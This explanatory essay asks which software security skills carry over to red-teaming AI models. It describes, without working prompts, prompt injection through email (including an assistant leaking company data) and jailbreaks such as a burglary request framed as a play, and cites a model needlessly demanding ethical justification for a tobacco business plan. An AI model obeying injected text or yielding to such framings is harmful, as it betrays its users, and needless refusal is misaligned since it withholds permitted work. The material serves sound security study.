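# Which Software Security Expertise Transfers to Red-Teaming AI Models

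## What do security auditors and AI red teams do?

Software security testers search computer systems for flaws before attackers find them. AI red teaming is a newer practice with a similar purpose. Red teamers deliberately try to make an AI model, or a product built on one, fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix the failure or judge how much it matters. Security testers seem like obvious recruits for this work, although AI models are made very differently from ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, often to a written plan. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its behaviour from training on text, and no plan explains why it gives a particular answer to a particular question.

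A security skill transfers if learning it on ordinary software improves a person's work on AI models. It may carry over unchanged or need adapting. A skill may also mislead experienced testers, so that they look in the wrong place or misinterpret what they find.

### Testing ordinary software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. Suppose an online shop shows customers their past orders at a web address that ends in the order number. If a customer can change the number and read a stranger's order, the shop has a vulnerability. Every page loads properly, so a tester can recognise the flaw only by knowing or guessing that the owner meant orders to be private. Such intentions belong in a design specification, a document that describes what each part of a system must do and how the parts fit together.

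There are two basic ways to find the shop's flaw. In a code audit, someone reads the source code (the text the programmers wrote), usually along with design documents, and notices that the code for fetching an order never checks who is asking. In a penetration test, someone with the owner's permission attacks the running shop, with or without its source code. In this case, the tester would log in as a customer and try other people's order numbers.

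Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve professionals, mostly from Central Europe, who attack systems on behalf of clients. The interviewees distinguished their jobs partly by how much the client tells them. In black-box testing, they work only with the system's inputs and outputs. In grey-box testing, they might also get some login details and a description of the architecture. In white-box testing, they get full access to the system or even its source code. Pure source-code reviews were rare because they cost so much, but the interviewees overwhelmingly wanted clients to move closer to white-box testing, since inside information saves time and lets them cover more of the system.

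The jobs they described run from a few days' work for one person to a month or more for a small team. With twelve interviewees behind them, the figures are best read as typical sizes:

| Type of test | Aim | Hidden from the client's staff? | Testers | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Check many machines for known flaws | Not typically | 1 | 2–4 |
| Penetration test | Break a single target thoroughly, hunting for new flaws too | Optional | 1–2 | 5–10 |
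| Internal network test | See how far an intruder who is already inside could get | Optional | 1–2 | 7–10 |
| Industrial control system test | Find flaws in plant and machinery controls without disrupting them | Never | 1–2 | 7–10 |
| Red teaming | Reach one agreed objective | Always | 3–4 | 30 or more |

A security red team imitates an attacker. It starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what harm would follow. It then pursues a specific goal, such as getting into the store where a company keeps its source code. The team can exploit any weak point, including an employee who can be talked into giving away a password. The exercise also tests whether the company's defenders notice. An auditor tries to find every serious flaw in a body of code, whereas a red team succeeds once it finds one working route to its goal, even if it misses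 many other flaws.

### How a language model comes to answer as it does

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Ordinary software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the reply one token at a time. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

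Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining. The weights are random at first. A training program feeds the model text from books, websites and computer code, and at each point compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe or a legal brief. It is not yet a good assistant, because it may well respond to a question with five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

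Next, developers train the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. They train it on example conversations with good answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. They also have people or other models score its answers, then adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers guide this training with a published behaviour specification, which describes how the model should behave. It may include a rule that the model should decline to help with a burglary, but it does not describe how the network produces the refusal.

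Training gives a model a tendency to refuse some requests, learned from examples and stored in the same weights as its grammar and knowledge of geography. The model may or may not refuse when a request looks unlike those examples, such as one written in a rare language or presented as part of a story, and developers mostly find out by testing such requests.

In the online shop, an auditor can point to the line of code that lacks a check, but a model has no such line. People wrote the training program, chose the text and decided which answers to reward, but nobody wrote a rule specifying the reply to a particular request. A tester with inside access, meaning access to a model's weights, internal activity or training data, can read every number in the weights file without learning why the model answered as it did.

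*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists this opacity among the core properties that distinguish AI from traditional software. It adds that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, while AI models succeed and fail in ways people routinely do not predict. The paper also notes that this contrast has limits, since ordinary software is opaque when a tester gets only a compiled program or a remote service, and researchers have made some progress in interpreting the inner workings of models. Security testers therefore have plenty of practice with systems they cannot see into, but less with a system whose own makers cannot look up an explanation of its behavior either.

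### Attacks on models, and three kinds of target

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The word comes from phones, which owners "jailbroke" to get round the manufacturer's restrictions. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) mentions a harmless example, a contest called HackAPrompt. At almost every level, contestants had to make a model print a silly, boastful phrase despite input filters and the instructions that the organisers had wrapped around each contestant's text.

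In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise an email containing a line that tells any AI reading it to finish with a fact about penguins. If the summary ends with a fact about penguins, the injection has worked. The user typed nothing unusual and may never learn why the fact appeared. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a more harmful version, in which an office assistant follows hidden instructions to collect a company's private data and send it to the attackers.

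The penguin case needs more than a model. The model is the trained network alone. The application is the model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it. A company that offers an AI email assistant therefore presents testers with three kinds of target:

- **Ordinary software**, such as the mail server and the login page. Programmers wrote all of it, and a failure usually means that someone reads, changes or blocks something they should not.
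- **A model inside an application**, here the assistant itself, which can read a mailbox and perhaps send messages. A failure can be an action, such as forwarding a confidential file.
- **A model alone**, with no mailbox and no tools. All it can do is produce output, so a failure is an output that someone judges harmful or wrong.

The attack surface, every point where an outsider can influence a system, differs between targets. For the model alone, it is mainly what the user types, though an attacker can also tamper with the training data. For the assistant, it includes every email a stranger sends. The assistant also has a trust boundary, a place where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. This boundary is hard to enforce because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, whereas a mail server can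 keep a stranger's message and its owner's commands in separate channels.

Testers can infer little about one target from results on another. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, written after a workshop in December 2024, observes that most exercises test a model in isolation and so miss failures that arise when it exchanges data with other software, such as a search engine or a weather app. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe parts can combine into a vulnerable system, and that the right controls can keep a system secure even when some of its parts are not. Jailbreaking a model therefore does not by itself show that any product built on it is in danger.

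### How red teaming came to AI

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the enemy American planners had in mind during the Cold War. The US military was formally using the term by the 1960s, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

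Invited attacks on computers began in the same decade, under other names. By then, several people could share one machine from separate terminals, so there was more risk that one user's program would read another's data. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tried to bypass the security controls of some early shared systems on the US government's behalf. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that a panel reporting to the Air Force in 1972 found that "tiger teams" of invited attackers had succeeded whenever they tried. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, describe how hackers, whom governments and the press had treated as criminals in the 1980s, later moved into consulting and company jobs. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of one hacker group, L0pht, to testify on security.

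Some years before chatbots became popular, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) proposed borrowing red teaming from computer security for use in AI. Its appendix lists open questions, including what skills are needed to undermine AI systems, how those skills are distributed, and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build them.

In 2018, a typical attack on AI altered an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. This took considerable technical skill, as Inie and colleagues point out. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone who could type a sentence could attempt an attack, and people were posting failures of each big company's new model online within hours of its release. This made the question about distribution, at least, much harder to answer by counting experts.

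The meaning of "red teaming" also broadened. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". That definition covers much that no penetration tester would have called a vulnerability. Some security people dislike the change. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one told Singh and colleagues; the job was to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment. When Feffer and colleagues compared six AI red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, they found that goals, team members, resources and reporting all varied. Some teams looked for national security risks and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. A skill might be valuable for one of these purposes and useless for the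 other, so a claim that security experts are good or bad at AI red teaming means little unless it specifies which kind.

The two professions have mostly worked separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the early stages of a security engagement, such as agreeing on terms with the client and scanning the target. They conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of security red teaming. They acknowledge an opposing view that software and AI are fundamentally different, and that adopting security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast.

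Their recommendations suggest that only some security expertise transfers. They want AI red teams to adopt written rules of engagement, which security teams already use to set out what testers may attack and how, and to adapt their tests to systems that behave differently from one run to the next. They also warn that many well-known AI flaws have no known fix, so testers can't expect a small code change to close each one, as it often does in ordinary software. This argument is drawn from the literature and does not measure whether people with a security background do better or worse at AI red-teaming.

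Any such measurement would have to separate several kinds of expertise. Design knowledge is what a tester knows about the intended structure and rules of the system under test, such as the fact that the shop's orders are private. Platform knowledge covers the technology beneath many systems, such as operating systems, web protocols or the way language models are trained. Flaw-pattern experience is familiarity with past flaws, which lets a tester recognise a new instance quickly. Design knowledge seems the least likely to transfer when the target is a model alone, because nobody designed its individual answers. It becomes useful again when the model is inside an email assistant, because programmers designed everything around the model.

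## How do auditors use what they know of a system's design?

Auditors use a design specification to learn how a system is structured and to judge whether it behaves as intended. A patient tester can often work out the structure without the specification, but it is harder to find another standard for judging the system's behavior.

Suppose a company has a program for expense claims. Under its design specification, managers may approve claims only from their own team. A manager who opens the approval page sees a list of the team's claims, each with a button. Pressing a button sends the server a request containing the claim's number, and the server runs code that amounts to this:

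```
if the user is a manager:
    approve the claim
```

The code never checks that the claimant and the manager are on the same team. Honest managers will not notice, because the page lists only claims they may approve. But a sales manager can approve an engineering claim by sending its number to the server, even if the claim is a friend's invented taxi fare.

### From first look to report

For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities. Ten were testers, who check software before its release, and fifteen were hackers, who search released software from outside, often for the bounties that companies pay for reported flaws. Both groups described much the same steps: gathering information, understanding the program, mapping its attack surface, exploring, recognising a vulnerability and reporting it. People also return to earlier steps,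 since a surprise during exploration may mean they have misunderstood the program. The expenses program helps show how much of each step an outsider has to reconstruct.

Before serious testing begins, the tester finds out what the program is for, what components it uses and what has gone wrong with it in the past. Someone inside the company can read the specification, the record of code changes and the list of past bugs, and can ask the developers which parts worry them. An old complaint that a manager had approved a claim from the wrong office would lead the tester almost directly to the missing check. An outsider has only public documentation, published vulnerability reports and what they can learn about the components from the running program. That may be enough to identify the technology, but the outsider probably won't learn the approval rule unless a user manual mentions it.

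Teams with many possible targets must first choose which to examine. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a later study of how teams find bugs, adds a step for selecting targets and gives evidence that teams do better when they work breadth-first, looking over many targets before examining any one in depth.

An auditor with the source code can learn how the program works by following a claim from the employee's form to the manager's approval and on to payroll. A diagram or a talk with a developer makes this faster, though the diagram may be out of date. The outsider has to infer how the program works from its behaviour, by submitting claims, logging in under different roles and watching what the browser sends. All this takes time, which is one reason the penetration testers in Happe and Cito's interviews wanted clients to share more information.

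Auditors can also map the attack surface more easily from inside, because the source code covers every request the server accepts, including requests that no page sends. For example, a travel agency's computer might upload hotel bills to the expenses program each night. An auditor would find the code that receives them, while a tester using the website might never learn of it. Automated tools have the same problem. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) explains that scanning tools rely on sample inputs to learn where a program's pages and functions are, and that an analyst may leave one out because they don't know it exists. Some tools crawl the site for unlisted pages, and a page found this way may itself be a vulnerability if it exposes private information.

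During exploration, testers try unusual inputs, read suspicious stretches of code, or both. A specification is a good source of experiments because every "only" or "never" in it is a rule that testers can try to break. The sentence about managers, for example, leads directly to a test with another team's claim. Testers without the specification use tricks that have worked elsewhere, such as changing a number in a request or repeating one user's request from another user's account. These tricks would lead to the same test, along with many others.

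The tester then has to recognise a bad result. Some results look wrong in any program, such as a server crash or an error message full of database commands. But when a sales manager approves an engineering claim, the server replies with its usual confirmation, so the tester has to know the design to see the problem.

Finally, the tester has to persuade someone to fix the flaw. An insider can name the rule, point to the line of code and talk to the developer in person. An outsider may not know whom to contact, and has to supply a demonstration that a sceptical stranger can repeat. Developers sometimes correct a tester's view of which flaws matter. Elder and colleagues took their results to the team behind OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, and learned that error messages revealing details of the source code were a low priority, because anybody could already read the code.

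### Two routes to the same missing check

A code auditor starts from the approval rule and looks for where the program enforces it. She searches for every piece of code that can mark a claim as approved, finds the check for managers and notices that nothing there compares teams. Another part of the program might still do this. For example, the server might use a database query that returns only claims from the manager's own team. To prove that a check is missing, she has to look everywhere it could be, and a good architecture diagram makes that much quicker. She then tries an approval on a test copy of the program to make sure.

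A black-box tester needs two accounts, one for an employee in engineering and one for a manager in sales. He files a small claim as the employee and notes its number. Then he logs in as the manager, confirms that the claim isn't on the approval page, and sends an approval request with its number anyway. The server approves the claim, so he has found the problem without seeing the code, perhaps faster than the auditor did.

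As with the online shop's private orders, though, neither tester could call this a flaw without knowing the company's rule. Another company might let any manager approve any claim, so that nobody waits for a refund while the boss is on holiday. The same code would be correct there, and both testers would have observed the same things. The black-box tester has a clue, because the approval page leaves out other teams' claims, but the designers may have shortened the list just for convenience. He can only report that any manager can approve any claim, and ask whether the company intended that.

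An auditor who relies on the specification can miss mistakes in the design itself. If managers count as members of their own teams, a program that followed the expenses rule exactly would let them approve their own claims, and an auditor who only compared the code with the design would find nothing wrong. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) distinguishes design flaws, which are high-level problems in a program's architecture, from implementation bugs, which are problems in the code. By these definitions, self-approval is a design flaw and the missing team check is an implementation bug. The black-box tester would see an improper approval in both cases and could not tell whether the designer or the programmer had made the mistake.

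### When inside knowledge gets in the way

Votipka and colleagues identified four factors that influence how people search for vulnerabilities: their experience of finding them, their knowledge of the underlying system, their access to the development process, and their motivation. Testers and hackers followed similar steps, but they had different kinds of experience and so knew different things about security.

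In the expenses case, the relevant experience is having seen other programs that check a user's role but not which record the user is changing. Knowledge of the underlying system is separate, and includes knowing that a web server receives whatever a person's computer sends, so leaving a claim off the page does not stop anyone from requesting it. Motivation affects which flaws people look for and how long they keep looking. A salaried tester may have a release date to meet and dozens of ordinary features to check, whereas a bounty hunter can pick any program that pays and leave it after an afternoon if it is dull.

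Access to the development process can both help and hinder auditors. Insiders hear about developers' assumptions, some of which are false. Suppose a developer explains that the server doesn't need to compare a manager's team with the claim's team, because managers only see their own team's claims. An alert auditor would spot the flaw from that explanation. But insiders can also absorb such assumptions. Someone who has worked with the approval page for a year may feel sure that managers *can't* approve other teams' claims, and so never try it, while an outsider who hasn't learned that assumption might.

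These findings come from people's accounts of their own work, so they can't show how often inside knowledge helps auditors or makes them miss flaws. Measuring this requires studies that apply several methods to the same software.

### Comparing methods on the same software

*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) used an earlier programming contest in which nine professional teams each spent 30 hours building a web application from the same specification. Three teams worked in Java, three in Perl and three in PHP. The application was a small community site where members took a personality test and looked for people they might like to meet. One of the site's own privacy rules was that two members could see each other's full names and email addresses only after both had agreed to be in contact.

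Finifter reviewed the source code of all nine programs, spending between 99 and 256 minutes on each. He used the specification and his knowledge of common web flaws to list possible flaws, searched for them, and then went through the code more broadly. He confirmed each suspicion by developing a working attack. The pair also ran a well-regarded automated black-box tool on every program and checked its findings by hand. The review found 71 vulnerabilities and the tool found 39. Both methods found 19 of the same vulnerabilities, making 91 distinct ones in total.

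Even that small overlap is misleading, because 18 of the 19 shared finds came from one Perl program. That program had no protection against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to pass malicious code to other visitors' browsers. In the other eight programs, only one of the 58 flaws was found by both methods.

The review did clearly better on flaws that let people bypass login or permission checks, such as the missing team check. Finifter and Wagner knew of no framework (ready-made code that programmers build on) that automatically prevents people from bypassing permissions. They considered such flaws fundamentally different from the others in their study because they "require correct policies". The tool found more of certain injection flaws, in which a program mistakes a user's text for a command. A tool can often detect these from the program's replies, whatever the program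 is for.

Finifter also missed 20 flaws that the tool found. In eight cases he had spotted a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he presumably knew the pattern and overlooked an instance. Another eight were in framework code, which he had not reviewed but the tool tested because it attacked the whole running site. The last four may have been beyond his skills or knowledge.

Source code can sometimes stand in for a design document. For 30 of the 91 vulnerabilities, the programmers had correctly used an available protection elsewhere in the same program. If one function applies a protection and a neighbouring function omits it, an auditor can reasonably guess what the programmers intended.

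Still, this experiment can't isolate the value of knowing the design. It compared a person who had the code and the specification with a tool that had neither, and any of those differences could explain the gap. One reviewer also produced all the manual results.

Austin and colleagues compared four techniques on three systems for storing health records. In systematic manual testing, people write test cases before running them. In exploratory manual testing, they improvise, guided by experience and what they have just seen. Automated penetration testing sends many malformed inputs to the running program, and automated static analysis scans the source code for suspicious patterns. Systematic testing found the most design flaws, while static analysis found the most implementation bugs. A likely reason is that a missing protection may leave no pattern in the code for a scanner to match, whereas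 a written test can check for it.

Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, which has nearly four million lines of code. A team of five researchers did much of the work, and 63 students on a graduate security course contributed results from their assignments. The students were mostly new to security, with a median of one year in industry. The two studies produced very different counts:

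| Technique | Vulnerabilities in Austin and colleagues' three systems | Vulnerabilities in OpenMRS | Of these, more severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 136 | 37 | 32 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 13 | 185 | 165 |
| Automated penetration testing | 732 | 23 | 17 |
| Automated static analysis | 1,516 | 823 | 142 |

Some of the contrast comes from how the two studies counted vulnerabilities. In the OpenMRS study, 787 correct alerts from the automated penetration-testing tools corresponded to 23 separate vulnerabilities. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted something closer to alerts. This would also help explain why automated penetration testing was the fastest technique in the first study, at 71 vulnerabilities an hour on one system, and the slowest in the second, at about one every two hours.

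The jump in exploratory testing has more to do with people. Austin and colleagues' testers spent 59 hours exploring their three systems. In the replication, 62 students spent three hours each, or 186 hours in total. They reported an average of 2.2 vulnerabilities an hour, compared with 1.2 for static analysis and 0.7 for systematic testing. But exploration was the last practical task of the course, and by then the students had written test cases for OpenMRS, run scanners on it and sorted real alerts from false ones. They knew the program well, even though they explored it without using the source code. The result fits the idea that understanding a system helps even a black-box tester, but there was no comparison group of students new to OpenMRS.

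The systematic tests show how far a general standard can replace a system's own specification. Elder and colleagues based these tests on a public list of security requirements for web applications. In one test, an administrator tries to create an account with a very common password, and the program should reject it. That requirement comes from the public standard, so a tester can apply it without consulting OpenMRS's designers. But a tester would need the system's own specification to know whether a sales manager may approve an engineer's taxi fare, because no general standard could cover that.

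What systematic testing finds also depends heavily on which requirements the testers choose. In the earlier study, 58 of the 137 test cases concerned logging, the records a program keeps of who did what, and 99 of the 136 vulnerabilities from systematic testing were logging failures. In the replication, only five of the 131 test cases concerned logging, and systematic testing found three such failures. Systematic testing may therefore have done well on design flaws in the earlier study partly because so many of its test cases concerned logging.

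Tools perform worse when their built-in assumptions don't fit the system. One of the two penetration-testing tools raised 2,537 alerts for a single type of flaw in OpenMRS, and 2,484 of them were false. Without the rule behind those alerts, 69% of the tool's alerts would have been correct, instead of 9%. Elder and colleagues suggest that adjusting or removing rules that don't fit the system could improve such tools. Doing that takes some knowledge of the system.

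As in Finifter and Wagner's study, the methods found mostly different vulnerabilities. Static analysis found 823, and the other techniques found only one of those. A company that replaced its testers with a scanner, or the reverse, would miss most of the flaws it had been finding and find others instead.

The rankings are out of date. AISLE, a security company, reports that its researchers used its AI analyser to discover 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, one of Austin and colleagues' three systems, in the first quarter of 2026. That was more than half of the security advisories published for OpenEMR on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in that quarter. A prominent independent audit in 2018 had disclosed 23. Any claim about whether people or tools find more vulnerabilities now needs a date. The expenses case needs a rule whether a person or a program does the reading.

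### Telling reviewers what to look for

Testers may also miss a flaw because they are thinking about something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. One was an error log that could contain a user's email address and unencrypted password. The other was the use of MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break.

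One group received no special instructions. The other three had to look for security problems, and two of these also received a checklist. The general checklist had 22 items, some irrelevant to the code, while the tailored one had seven, all relevant. Both checklists covered the planted flaws.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
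| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say that participants told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but the eight is a ratio of odds, meaning the number who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. The instruction alone roughly tripled the share of participants who detected the outdated method and raised the share who detected the logged password from 3% to 46%. Adding the checklists to the instruction made no significant difference.

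Nobody could have learned much about passwords from a short instruction, so many participants in the first group probably had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. One admitted to reviewing the code for its structure and readability "instead of security". Another assumed that someone else would assess the code's security.

Of those who received the instruction without a checklist, 39% still missed the outdated method, most often because, they said, they lacked knowledge or experience. The only developer who found the logged password without prompting already knew to look for this kind of mistake, having worked at a bank that sent staff warning emails about it.

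Professional auditors would probably gain much less from the instruction, because they already look for security problems as part of their job. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were preparing it spotted both flaws. The figures also come from people who were willing to finish the experiment, and 357 of the 522 who opened it left before the end.

The experiment mostly did not test design knowledge, because neither planted flaw depended on a rule specific to one company. Some participants' comments still touched on it. One said the seriousness of the leak would depend on who could read the logs and who could read the database. Another had missed the outdated method, expecting "that this could be configured in another part of the software". Seeing the rest of the system would have settled both points.

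### Five kinds of auditor skill

An auditor's skill has at least five parts. Design knowledge, platform knowledge and flaw-pattern experience are three of them. Another is an attacker's habits of attention, meaning a readiness to ask what a dishonest or careless person could make the system do. The last is reporting, the ability to show someone else what is wrong and why it matters. Each plays a part in the expenses case, and a tester who lacks one can sometimes find a substitute:

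| Skill | In the expenses program | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Knowing that managers may approve only their own team's claims | User manuals, hints on the screen, a question to the owner |
| Platform knowledge | Knowing that a person can send the server requests that the page doesn't offer | Technical documentation, a colleague who knows web servers |
| Flaw-pattern experience | Having seen programs that check a user's role but not the record | Published lists of common flaws, automated scanners |
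| An attacker's habits of attention | Asking what a dishonest manager would try | An explicit instruction to look for security problems |
| Reporting | Showing a developer how to repeat the approval and which rule it breaks | A patient developer who will investigate a vague report |

The evidence for these parts is uneven. Braz and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of attention, because two of their groups differed only in whether they were told to think about security. None of these experiments gave one group of testers a specification and withheld it from a similar group, so the case for design knowledge rests more on practitioners' accounts and on examples in which the same behaviour is right at one company and wrong at another.

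Design knowledge is also the part of an auditor's expertise most closely tied to a single system. An auditor who moves from the expenses program to a hospital's patient records keeps most of the other skills but has to learn who may see and change what. This is routine with ordinary software, because there is usually a document to read or a developer to ask. A language model's weights and training data cannot replace such a document.

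## How can a tester judge and prove a flaw in a model without a design to check against?

Testers can judge a model's answers against the behaviour specifications that several AI developers now publish, although nobody writes a design specification for individual answers. OpenAI has published its version, the Model Spec, since 2024. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the latest revision, dated October 29, 2026, which organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

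*Claude's new constitution* (2026) announces Anthropic's rewritten constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude, and the reasons for them. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Rules are easier to test than virtues. A tester can try to make a model break the rule "Don't give out private information", whereas two testers could read the same reply and disagree about whether it was thoughtful.

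Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page draft, focuses on keeping humans in control of AI. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is meant to guide model development from 2027. If a tester found a current Microsoft model departing from the draft, the departure would be worth knowing about but hardly a breach, because the draft is a plan for later models.

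Writing model specs is a new practice. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little independent guidance on how to do it and identifies eight open problems.

### What a behaviour specification can settle

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly so that people can tell a bug from a feature. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it violates the Spec if it first insists that the user justify the business ethically. A red teamer who looked only for harmful help might have marked the plan as a flaw and the demand for justification as correct.

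Each rule also has an authority level. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply no matter what anyone asks, while instructions can override defaults. A model that insults a user has broken the default against abuse, unless the user asked to be roasted. So a tester who reports an insulting reply has to include the conversation that led to it, because the reply alone doesn't show whether the model broke a rule.

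Companies that build on OpenAI's models can add their own instructions, which rank below OpenAI's and above the user's. A tester can learn from OpenAI's Model Spec that an expenses assistant should put the company's instructions before an employee's, but only the company can say what its own rules are, such as whether a manager may approve another team's claims.

The Model Spec doesn't link its rules to the parts of the system that carry them out. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". An auditor of ordinary software can search the code for the place that enforces a rule, but a tester working from the Model Spec has to write prompts that might break the rule and try them.

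OpenAI also revises the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October one makes five, so a finding that cites the Spec needs the version's date as well as the rule. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so a model's departure from it may be something the company already knows about and is working on.

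Some cases remain undecided however carefully the tester reads the model's specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on generated scenarios in which a model must sacrifice one legitimate principle to satisfy another. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence predicted problems in the specifications, including contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. The researchers built the scenarios to force such conflicts, so we can infer little from the count about how often ordinary users run into one, but an attacker can build such scenarios too.

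Mowshowitz has a related complaint about the October revision. Red teamers tend to bring difficult cases, and he argues that many of the new examples are no help with those because several considerations already settle the examples' answers.

Models do not always follow the documents even where the meaning is clear. *SpecEval* (2025) broke developers' specifications into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the replies. This is a minimum standard, since a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules when judged by the developer's own model. Across 16 models from six developers, *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI has since released its own test suite, on which GPT-5 and later models follow the Model Spec more consistently than earlier ones. OpenAI says a small part of the improvement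 comes from measuring old models against newer rules.

### Reproducing a failure

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot refuses to help with a burglary when asked directly, but gives practical advice on getting into a locked house when the request is written as a scene from a play. The developer's specification rules out that advice, so the finding is worth reporting. In ordinary security work, the tester would reproduce the failure, explain its cause, rate its severity and check the fix.

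Flaws are harder to judge and prove in a generative model than in traditional software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on the experience of Microsoft's AI red team, describes three unknowns that remain after a prompt has drawn out a harmful reply: how likely it or a similar prompt is to do so again, why it worked, and whether the reply really counts as harm. Traditional vulnerabilities are "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". The paper is referring here to harmful content. If an assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger, the harm is clear, but the other two unknowns remain.

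The first unknown comes partly from the random choice of tokens. The expenses program gives the same improper approval every time it receives the same request, but the chatbot might refuse the burglary scene nine times and answer on the tenth. A screenshot of the tenth reply proves that the failure can happen, but a developer also wants to know how often it does. So the tester might send the request 200 times and count 14 failures, a rate of 7%. With a sample of this size, the true rate plausibly lies between about 4% and 11%.

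Some failures can be seen only in how often a model produces a given output. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses, leaving their gender unstated. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss is not a flaw, so the only result to reproduce was the proportion of pictures showing each gender.

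Clean results mislead testers most easily. If a failure has probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who stops after 200 tries has a 0.999^200, or about 82%, chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a tester sees no failures. The tester finds the failure rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* tries by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

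| Clean tries | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even the last row offers little reassurance for a popular product. If users make a million such requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, and testers can break that assumption without noticing. Suppose a tester sends ten versions of the burglary scene 20 times each and gets 200 clean replies. If the outcome depends mostly on the wording, so that each version either nearly always fails or nearly always doesn't, the extra 19 tries of each version add almost nothing. The tester then has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1.5%. Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness of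 the replies to that prompt, so the tester has to vary the prompts to learn about the ones people will actually send.

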